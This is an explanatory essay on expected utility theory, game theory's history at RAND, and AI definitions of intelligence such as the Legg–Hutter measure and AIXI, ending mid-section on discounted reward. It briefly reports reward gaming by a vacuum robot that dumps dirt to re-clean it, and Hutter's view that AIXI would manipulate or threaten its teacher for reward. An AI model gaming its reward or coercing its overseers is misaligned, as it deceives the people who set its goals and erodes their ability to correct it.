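# Intelligence as rational goal pursuit in game theory and AI, and the charge that it makes monomaniacs

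## What rationality, utility and intelligence mean here

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when one is unsure what will follow from each option. Game theory extends it to cases where the result also depends on what others choose. In both fields a rational agent is one that maximises expected utility: it gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes it prefers, and picks the action with the best average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Much of artificial intelligence research took over this standard and came to treat intelligence as skill in meeting it. Many people have then concluded that a very intelligent agent would look far into the future and bend everything towards one aim. Their argument has four steps:

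1. To be rational is to maximise expected utility.
2. To be intelligent is to be good at maximising expected utility.
3. So a more intelligent agent makes longer plans.
4. So a more intelligent agent pursues its goal more single-mindedly.

The word "so" makes the steps seem more closely connected than they are, because one can accept or reject each separately. Someone may think expected utility is the right account of rational choice but that intelligence is something else, such as the capacity to learn or to understand other people. Someone who accepts both definitions may point out that a brilliant agent with no interest in next year has no reason to plan for it. And a person who plans thirty years ahead may have several goals at once, such as a marriage, a career and an orchard.

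### Means and ends

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever goals one has, without judging the goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates its failure with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the open window is his only way out, yet he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He fails to take the means to his goal, though he believes nothing false and there is nothing wrong with the goal itself. In another example from the entry, a madman wants a nuclear war and presses the button that he knows will start one. His intentions fit his beliefs and his goal, so by the instrumental standard he has made no mistake.

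Anyone who finds fault with the madman has to reason about ends, asking whether a goal is worth having. David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denied that reason can do this, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action, in which a person weighs ends, means and side effects, from value-rational action, which a person takes because he believes it is worth doing whatever the outcome.

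Many philosophers read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which makes him a less secure source for the modern view than people often assume. On his account, only beliefs can be true or false, so reason can condemn the false belief behind a bad choice of means but not, strictly, the choice itself. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, held that some commands of reason bind people regardless of what they want. Another worry is that a goal may give someone a reason to pursue the means only if the goal is itself worth pursuing, in which case instrumental rationality could not stand on its own. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, described this worry as the source of much recent interest in the subject.

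The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the orthodox theory as "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Critics and decision theorists largely agree that the theory leaves these questions out, but they disagree about whether an account of intelligence can leave them out too.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

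In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Pacuit and Roy describe strategic interaction this way in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. Price wars and arms races are both games in this sense. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, with a move for every situation that could arise. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

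The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% risk of death from cobras. If nobody is chasing him, the choice is easy, because the rocks and cobras don't respond to his plans. In a second version, he is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank will shoot him if she has picked the same bridge. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he should avoid it. But she can work that out too, and he knows she can, so the reasoning continues without end.

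The solution is for both to randomise. Suppose each cares only about whether he gets across alive. In equilibrium, he takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the bridge with rocks 33% and the bridge with cobras 37%, while she waits at those bridges about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. He goes most often to the most dangerous bridge because she guards it least. He survives just under 60% of the time, and neither can do better by changing plans alone.

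The calculation takes his wish to live and her wish to kill him as given. Once the players randomise, every choice is a gamble, so the calculation also needs a way to compare gambles. Expected utility provides one. According to an encyclopedia article also called *Game Theory*, a standard assumption of the field is that the players maximise expected utility and that this is common knowledge among them.

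### Expected utility and the four axioms

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A risky choice can depend on the sizes of the gaps between these numbers as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The theory therefore has to explain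 where the sizes of the gaps come from.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, got them from preferences between lotteries. A lottery in their sense is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They asked what an agent's preferences between lotteries would have to be like for the numbers to exist, and their answer was four axioms, which LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a page on a forum about reasoning and AI, sets out briefly:

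- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C.
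- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A and otherwise C to a lottery with the same chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

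An example shows how the proof works. A patient with a damaged leg faces three possible outcomes. The best is to walk normally, the worst is to lose the leg, and the middle one, B, is to live with a limp. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then offer the patient a choice between the limp for certain and an operation that restores the leg with some probability and otherwise costs it. Suppose the patient is indifferent when the chance of success is 70%. The operation has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and since the patient rates the limp as exactly as good, B has a utility of 0.7 too. (Health economists put questions of this kind to real patients and call the method the standard gamble.)

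Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. Independence allows one to replace the limp, wherever it appears as a prize, with the 70% operation. An even chance of a limp or a lost leg thus becomes a 35% chance of walking normally, which the patient must like less than a 40% chance. Any lottery, however complicated, reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the patient prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

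### What the number records

The 0.7 represents a preference, not how happy a patient with a limp is compared with one without. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and the word still suggests this. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary decision theorists typically mean only that the agent prefers one thing to another. For the same reason, two people's numbers cannot be compared. Another patient might also settle on 0.7 while dreading all three outcomes far more.

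The number does not measure selfishness either. A parent who would die to save a child can satisfy every axiom. This is easy to miss because economists often add self-interest to the theory without saying so. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, observe that a self-interested player who maximises payoff should accept any offer above zero. Chimpanzees have done this in some experiments, while human players sometimes also consider fairness, and so fall short of what some would call the ideal. But a person who would rather get nothing than accept an insulting share breaks none of the four axioms. This person violates only the assumption of self-interest, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require.

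The number also need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have objected that an agent that can be described as maximising expected utility may not really have those utilities, since other descriptions, with stranger beliefs and a different rule of choice, fit the same preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and defined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently desires, which makes it close to a tautology that agents maximise utility. That is harmless in economics, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a machine will behave.

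The first step of the chain is widely accepted in the profession as a claim about instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory, but lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Whether every capable agent must satisfy the axioms is a separate and more contested question. The first step also needs Hume's premise, or something like it, if it is meant to cover all of rationality.

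### From rationality to intelligence

Pothos and Pleskac sort theories of rationality into two families, one concerned with whether choices are consistent with a set of principles and the other with how well someone achieves particular goals. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem belongs to the first family. Definitions of intelligence more often concern achievement. Hochberg (2023), who proposes a general theory of intelligence covering organisms and machines, starts from "the ability to achieve goals" and builds his framework around solving problems and planning. The rational agent of AI textbooks is a system that picks the action it expects to score best on its performance measure, which rates how well things have gone.

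An agent can have consistent preferences and still fail to get what it wants. A gambler who is certain that the phase of the moon governs the roulette wheel may have flawless preferences between lotteries, bet exactly as they require, and lose everything. If intelligence comes in degrees, as the second step of the chain supposes, the differences must lie largely outside the axioms, in how accurate an agent's beliefs are and how many options it can think of and compare. So a more intelligent agent, in this sense, gets more of what it already wants, and the definition doesn't restrict what it can want.

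Intelligence can also be defined without putting goals at the centre. According to MindBlog's (2026) summary, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defines it as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. He adds that intelligence is social, because much of any agent's surroundings consists of other predictors. Someone who prefers this definition could reject the second step of the chain and still expect greater intelligence to bring better prediction. To work out how better prediction would affect an agent's plans, we need to distinguish two things that the everyday term "long-term thinking" covers.

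### Foresight and patience

Foresight is how far ahead an agent can predict and plan with useful accuracy. Patience is how much the agent cares about later outcomes compared with earlier ones, so it is part of what the agent wants rather than an ability.

Economists and AI researchers usually express patience as a discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which an outcome's weight shrinks with each step into the future. Writing γ for the discount factor and u₀, u₁, u₂ for the utilities that arrive now, after one step and after two, the agent maximises the expected value of

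u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

One agent can predict events accurately for ten years but has a yearly discount factor of 0.5. A benefit worth 100 that arrives in ten years counts for 100 × 0.5¹⁰ today, or about 0.1, so the agent foresees the benefit but will give it up for almost any small pleasure now. A second agent has a discount factor of 0.99, so the same benefit counts for about 90, but this agent can predict only a month ahead and cannot tell which of today's actions would lead to the benefit. Better predictions would lengthen the second agent's plans but barely change the first agent's. The doctor who smokes is much like the first agent, since more medical knowledge would not change what she does.

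Neither agent is making a mistake by the instrumental standard, because an agent's discount factor is part of its preferences. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater. People who think reason itself requires prudence disagree, but they are judging the agent's ends. Inferring that a more intelligent agent will plan further ahead therefore requires an assumption about its patience as well as its foresight.

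### One number and one concern

Monomania is the pursuit of one goal, valuing anything else only as a means to it. A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, but this doesn't mean the agent has only one goal. The number can combine many separate concerns, just as the price a buyer will pay for a house can reflect everything the buyer likes about it.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a job that pays $4,000 a month with 30 days of holiday a year and one that pays $5,000 a month with 15 days. Her preferences happen to fit a simple rule that gives one point for every thousand dollars a month and a tenth of a point for every day of holiday. The first job scores 4 + 3 = 7 and the second 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so she takes the first. If the second paid $6,000, it would score 7.5 and she would take it instead. She maximises a single number while caring about two things and trading one against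 the other. A man who gives points only for money would take the second job at either salary, and would go on holiday only if rest helped him earn more. Both satisfy the axioms, but only he is a monomaniac by the definition above.

Putting everything on one scale requires the agent to be able to make the comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests there may be no answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than that of a happy libertine, but a utility function covering both lives has to supply one. Someone may object to this requirement, known as completeness, but the objection applies more to the woman who weighs pay against holidays than to the man who counts only money, since he has nothing to weigh. The step from maximising utility to single-mindedness needs a further premise, either about what the agent wants to begin with or about what happens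 to a mixture of wants as the agent gets better at satisfying them.

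## How game theory's idea of rationality became AI's idea of intelligence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Its utility theory gave economists a way to measure what the players of a game win and lose. Military planners, management scientists and textbook writers then worked with the theory's idea of maximising an expected number, but dropped parts of the theory that its founders thought essential. In 2007 two AI researchers used the same idea to define intelligence.

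### Game theory at RAND

During the Second World War the mathematician Warren Weaver directed the Applied Mathematics Panel, which advised the American military. He wanted an index of "military worth" that would combine the gains and losses of an operation in one figure. In 1945 he wrote that this index was closely related to the economists' concept of utility, and he recommended von Neumann and Morgenstern's account. The economist Roy Weintraub describes this in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (2016), a review of two histories of the period.

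After the war the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force, continued the panel's approach. Its chief mathematician, John D. Williams, encouraged his colleagues to study games that resembled air combat. In a duel, for example, a pilot closing on a bomber has to decide when to fire. An early shot will probably miss, but waiting may give the enemy the first good shot. In a "silent" duel neither side knows whether the other has already fired.

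With peacetime budgets, planners now had to decide which projects to pay for. In 1947 George Dantzig, who worked for the Air Force, formulated linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources when costs and outputs rise in proportion. Air Force planners were soon organising the Berlin airlift, which took 14% of the service's budget. Their methods for matching aircraft, crews and cargo developed into algorithms over several years. The mathematics of two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss was closely related to Dantzig's, so game theory at RAND largely became a branch of the general theory of optimisation.

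This work is also directly linked to AI. Richard Bellman, a mathematician whom the Office of Naval Research drew into its programme on games, later developed dynamic programming at RAND in the 1950s. This method finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the value of the situations they lead to. Researchers later adopted his equations for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

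### Rationality without judgement

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, the historians and philosophers of science Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013) call this way of thinking "Cold War rationality" and describe it as optimising, formal, algorithmic and mechanical. Its proponents disagreed about much, but they generally assumed that rationality could be written down as rules that give the same result whoever applies them. On an older view, reason also includes the judgement needed to see when a rule doesn't fit a case.

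Game theory suited the newer view because its strategies specify a move for every situation that could arise. Once both players have handed their strategies to a referee, the referee can play the game without them. This had an obvious appeal in a nuclear crisis. Erickson and colleagues write that people turned to such methods for "decisions too consequential to be left to human reason alone".

The same feature worried critics at the time. Herman Kahn, a strategist who wrote about how to fight and deter nuclear wars, believed the principles of rational choice could explain everything about them. Strategists often compared a nuclear standoff to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought people under such pressure could not reason the way Kahn supposed. He proposed that one side should make small concessions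 and invite the other to match them, so that neither would have to play chicken.

The search for rules extended well beyond strategy. Robert Bales, a social scientist at Harvard, put three or four people in a room full of recording devices and had observers sort everything they did into twelve categories, such as "Agrees" and "Shows Tension". He concluded that all small groups pass through the same phases. Van Dongen (2014) reports in *The historical contingency of rationality* that the Air Force paid Bales to apply the results to air defence, and calls this a very awkward example of the movement.

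### The historians' reservations

Erickson and colleagues caution that the Cold War rationalists were never unified enough to form a school, which complicates any story in which game theory taught a generation to think like machines. Weintraub, who admires their book, objects more generally to histories in which each theory leads neatly to the next. Game theory was not the same thing in 1944 as in 1950 or 1960. Erickson goes further in a second book, *The World the Game Theorists Made*, and describes game theory as a cluster of metaphors, notations and techniques held together by accidents of history.

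Game theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, are unlikely sources for a theory of single-minded maximisation. Morgenstern despised the mainstream economics of his day, and von Neumann thought its optimisation methods too narrow to deal with conflict between individuals and groups. Much of their book is about coalitions, including who will join them and how members will divide the winnings. Von Neumann hoped this work would help explain the breakdown of European society before the war. John Nash later suggested recasting any such cooperative game as a game between separate players by treating their negotiations as moves. This hid questions of power and trust in the players' talks before the game, and military planners, who cared about exactly those questions, found the result less useful.

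Biologists later showed that game theory doesn't require rational players. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to study animal conflict. In their models an animal inherits its strategy, and natural selection favours the strategies that leave more offspring. Maynard Smith's stable strategies turned out to be a kind of Nash equilibrium, although he had not heard of Nash's work. A population can therefore reach an equilibrium without any of its members calculating it.

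Van Dongen's reservation is that Erickson and colleagues explain the decline of Cold War rationality better than its rise. Its rise is puzzling because game theory had very few practical successes in the war rooms where people expected it to work. He suggests that politics may have helped. Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear knowledge and lost access to those in power, while von Neumann, whose committee recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, received the Medal of Freedom. Perhaps the generals liked von Neumann's conclusions more than his mathematics. Van Dongen offers this only as a hypothesis, and the two careers could fit several other explanations.

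These reservations weaken the claim that the 1944 theory had to lead to a mechanical picture of the mind, but they don't affect the narrower historical point that the part of game theory about maximising a number spread most easily.

### Herbert Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, objected to the standard. He worked on Air Force planning, taught at Carnegie's business school, and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In the mid-1950s he helped write one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Erickson and colleagues count him among the people who shaped Cold War rationality, and he shared the belief that one could write down thinking as a procedure. But he considered the economists' idea of rationality, achieving the best outcome for a given goal, unrealistic and incomplete because it left out how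 the agent reaches a decision.

Simon's alternative was bounded rationality, an account of choice by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power. In chess, for example, a perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move that guarantees the best result. This procedure is easy to state, but nobody can carry it out because there are far too many lines. Human players look at a few promising moves and stop when they find one that seems good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Since neither of two such players is fully maximising, comparing them requires looking at how they search.

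A defender of expected utility can reply that thinking is an action like any other. It takes time, and a rational agent will stop when further thought is no longer worth that time. This reply preserves the theory as an ideal, but the agent now has to work out how much thinking is worthwhile, which is often harder than the original problem. The designer can instead do the calculation, by looking for the best program that will run on a given machine. Even then, as Simon argued, what counts as intelligent behaviour depends on the machine as well as the goal, and a more capable agent may differ from a less capable one mainly in being better at choosing what to ignore.

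### The rational agent in AI

Some AI researchers started by trying to imitate human thought, and others by trying to build machines that reasoned by the laws of logic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook, reviewed these aims and chose a different one, the design of rational agents. An agent in their sense is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Whether its choice is rational depends on the performance measure mentioned earlier, what the agent has perceived, and what it already knows.

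The designer supplies the performance measure. Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it sucks up. It can score well by emptying its bag onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. They advise awarding points for a clean floor instead. This works for vacuum cleaners, but it leaves all the judgement about ends to the designer. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig warned that people often cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.

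AI researchers openly acknowledged their field's debt to economics. Steve Omohundro, who predicted that very different AI systems would share certain drives, described rational economic behaviour as the foundation of modern AI. Marcus Hutter made a more ambitious claim in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), that "most, if not all known facets of intelligence" can be formulated as maximising some utility function. In his framework, the system receives credits over time, and its utility is the sum of its future credits.

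How much this claim establishes depends on what "can be formulated as" means. With enough freedom in choosing the function, the claim is nearly a tautology, like Samuelson's definition of utility. Hutter later gave a better argument in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He considers a machine that produces one true statement after another without ranking or using them. Its reasoning is faultless, yet few people would think it very intelligent. He concludes that rationality is hard to define without some notion of a goal, and that if rationality means reasoning towards a goal, there is no intelligence without one. The example shows that intelligence takes more than correct reasoning, but not that the missing ingredient must be a number to maximise, since a curious person also picks out which truths are worth pursuing.

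### The Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, turned this idea into a scale for measuring every possible agent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they began by collecting definitions from psychologists. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, called the fundamental faculty "judgement, otherwise called good sense". Legg and Hutter drew out the shared ideas of success, learning and adaptation, and summarised them in their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

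The summary omits Binet's word, "judgement". This may not be a great loss, because the summary does cover the practical sense and adaptation to circumstances that he went on to mention. But when ordinary people praise someone's judgement, they often mean the person's choice of goals as well, which the summary doesn't cover.

Legg and Hutter then needed a way to tell the agent its goal. Building it in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs, cats and any machine that cannot follow language. They therefore gave the agent a second input channel, the reward, a number that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, as a dog learns a trick for treats. Its goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always seeks reward, but the environment determines what earns reward and so, in a broader sense, what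 the goal is.

They conceded that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any objective, but argued that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. This justifies leaving it out of a test, but not quite concluding that it doesn't exist.

The measure itself is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1 so that the sums stay finite. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

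Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, but they had a further reason for favouring simple ones. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, and Legg and Hutter regard its proper use as part of intelligence. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents that apply it, at least on average.

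### A calculation with two environments

Suppose only two environments existed. In each, the agent presses a left or a right button ten times and earns 0.1 for every correct press. In the steady environment, left is always correct. In the alternating one, the correct button goes left, right, left, right and so on. Pretend that the shortest programs for them are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be longer.)

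One agent always presses left. A second agent, a learner, presses left twice and right once to gather evidence, then plays perfectly. Its third press is a mistake in the steady environment, and its second and third presses are mistakes in the alternating one.

| Agent | Reward, steady | Reward, alternating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0/8 + 0.5/32 ≈ 0.141 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 ≈ 0.138 |

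The agent that learns nothing comes out slightly ahead because it suits the simpler environment. Across the full range of environments this would rarely help it, since most of them reward something other than pressing left. But the result also depends on the programming language, because a program that takes 5 bits in one language may take 4 in another. If the alternating environment took 4 bits instead of 5, its weight would be 1/16, and the order would reverse, with the learner scoring about 0.163 and the other agent about 0.156.

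Neither agent plays as well as possible. The best agent presses left first, which is correct in both environments. It still cannot tell which one it is in, but the steady environment has four times the weight, so it treats that one as 80% likely and presses left again. If the second press earns a reward, it keeps pressing left, and if not, it alternates from then on. It collects 1.0 in the steady environment and 0.9 in the alternating one, for a score of about 0.153.

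This is a small version of AIXI, the agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with more weight on simpler ones. It then discards those that conflict with what it has observed and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. The textbook account of a rational agent does not specify what the agent should believe before it observes anything. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that AIXI does, and so defines an agent's behaviour essentially completely. By construction, no agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions and shows that, under certain assumptions, the extended agent is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

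### What the measure leaves out

No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says AIXI may overcome all the problems of earlier reinforcement learning "except computational" ones, but those were the problems that concerned Simon. The measure gives two agents with the same behaviour the same score even if one takes a second to choose its move and the other takes a century. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to make a practical test by sampling environments at random, since it is impossible to go through them all. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence, but notes that brute-force versions of such algorithms would need very rapid growth in computing power to improve steadily.

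The simplicity weighting is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who shares this doubt could keep the informal definition but choose other weights. The choice of weights can determine which agent counts as more intelligent, as the two buttons show.

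The formula gives other people no special place. A rival or a friend is part of the program that produces rewards, and an agent scores for understanding them only as far as this helps it collect more reward. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the rewarded behavior is good, so an environment that rewards torturing prisoners counts as much as an equally complex one that rewards curing them.

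Yet the measure does not support the idea that an intelligent agent is devoted to one project. An agent that wanted only to collect stamps and ignored its reward would score badly, because few environments reward stamp collecting. To score high, an agent has to take up whatever task it meets, which is closer to versatility than to obsession. If AIXI is single-minded about anything, it is the reward signal itself, and Hutter does not find this reassuring. He thinks AIXI would probably learn to trust a teacher, but would also probably manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He leaves open whether such an agent would be friendly or a psychopath.

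### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

The Legg–Hutter measure defines intelligence by reward but gives no method for building an intelligent machine. *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes one. Sutton had suggested years earlier that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides by Precup, quotes this view as the "reward hypothesis". The 2021 paper adds that the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social intelligence, exist because they help an agent to maximise reward. It concludes that an agent that learned well enough by trial and error in a rich environment could acquire most or all of them.

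One of the paper's examples is a squirrel whose reward is food. To eat well, it has to recognise nuts, climb for them, remember where it buried them and hide those places from other squirrels. It doesn't need a separate goal of having a good memory. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which has to develop a similar variety of skills.

In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), the researcher Herbert Roitblat replies that the thesis is too vague to mean much. He says Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and instead repeat that reward is enough because intelligent behaviour is consistent with it. He has a point about the squirrel. One can always explain afterwards how an ability served some reward, but that doesn't show that a machine would acquire the ability by learning from reward alone. Still, the prediction about trial-and-error learning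 is more definite than he allows, since it would count against the prediction if an agent learned for a long time in a rich environment and failed to develop language.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. The critics argue for keeping several rewards separate because animals seem to work this way. The critics also think an agent driven by one number is more likely to behave unsafely.

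For example, a city might have to choose among three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and convenience. A planner who adds the two scores with fixed weights will never choose the balanced plan. With equal weights it gets 4 and the others get 5, and unequal weights raise one of the others above 5. Most people would probably want the balanced plan. A planner who rates each plan by its lower score will choose it, because it gets 4 and the others get 0. This rule also gives each plan a single number, so the example counts against simple weighted sums but not against single numbers in general. Separate rewards also make it easier to respond if the city's priorities change, because a planner who has kept both scores can weigh them again, while one who has recorded only the combined number has to start over.

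Large language models complicate the dispute because they acquired much of their general ability by learning to predict text, without pursuing a reward in the world, although developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning. Training a model to predict text improves the accuracy of its predictions, but that doesn't show that the finished model maximises anything. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns agents that do.

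### Agüera y Arcas's genealogy

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who defines intelligence as prediction, instead traces the maximising view to Jeremy Bentham in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In 1817 Bentham published a table of the pleasures and pains that move people to act, as part of a plan to give each a positive or negative value. If people act to increase their own total, then acting intelligently means maximising value, and a good government maximises the total for everyone.

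Agüera y Arcas turns next to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 described the market as something like a vast decentralised mind that allocates resources better than any individual could. Agüera y Arcas reads this as a formal version of the idea that intelligence, individual or collective, is the optimisation of economic value. He then turns to the Extropians, a libertarian and futurist movement that grew out of a 1990 manifesto by the philosopher Max More, who was enthusiastic about charging people for the air they breathe. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later made the dangers of superintelligence famous, took part in the Extropians' online discussions, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. Its wiki suggests "a really powerful optimization process" as an alternative term for a superintelligence.

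Agüera y Arcas thinks this explains why so many utilitarians fear AI. They believe that intelligence means relentlessly maximising some quantity, so they expect a superintelligent machine to behave as they say they would. He adds that today's rationalists have matured and that almost none of them would put a meter on the air. In his notes he quotes Bostrom as saying that he is not "any kind of utilitarian", and doubts that most utilitarians would act on their theory.

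The personal connections in the last part of this history are real, but the earlier links are weaker. Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure, while decision theorists now use it to mean a record of preferences. Agüera y Arcas moves from Bentham to Hayek without mentioning von Neumann and Morgenstern, so he leaves out the point at which the meaning changed. The link to Hayek is also doubtful. Hayek argued in his 1945 essay that no single mind could gather the knowledge needed to work out the best use of a society's resources. The market he described has no overall aim, but lets people with different aims adjust to one another through prices.

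Expected utility theory requires a person's choices to be consistent, not ethical. Suppose a father has one dose of medicine and gives it to his own child, although two strangers' children need it more. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally would say that he acted wrongly. Under expected utility theory, his choice is rational as long as it is consistent with his other choices. The theory also doesn't define a combined utility for him to maximize, because it doesn't put his utilities and the strangers' on a common scale.

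The one serious link between expected utility theory and Bentham's utilitarianism is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that the preferences of each individual and of society as a whole satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, which is close to Bentham's conclusion. But the theorem assumes that a society should have the same kind of preferences as a single rational person, and it doesn't determine the weights. Someone who accepts expected utility for individuals can therefore reject either that assumption or any proposed set of weights.

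The genealogy therefore explains how one online community came to think about superintelligence better than it explains how AI got its definition of intelligence. The textbook definitions and the Legg–Hutter measure come more directly from decision theory and the mathematics of optimisation. But Agüera y Arcas's main objection doesn't depend on the history. He thinks no living thing can rank everything it needs on one scale, because food can't replace rest, and beyond a certain amount more of either is no use. If he is right, the objection applies whether the scale measures pleasure or preference.

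## Whether greater intelligence brings a longer planning horizon

The third step in the argument from rationality to single-mindedness is that a more intelligent agent plans further ahead. An agent can plan only as far ahead as both its foresight and its patience allow. Greater intelligence plausibly improves foresight, but it is less clear why it would change patience, or how much foresight an agent can gain in a world that is hard to predict.

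### Discounted reward

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses the discount factor γ along with the reward, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards. If every reward is 1, this sum is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough horizon of 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The weight given to a reward falls gradually with delay, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon. When γ is 0.9, a reward 10 steps away counts for 35% of its value, and one 50 steps away counts for about 0.5%. When γ is 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for 61%.

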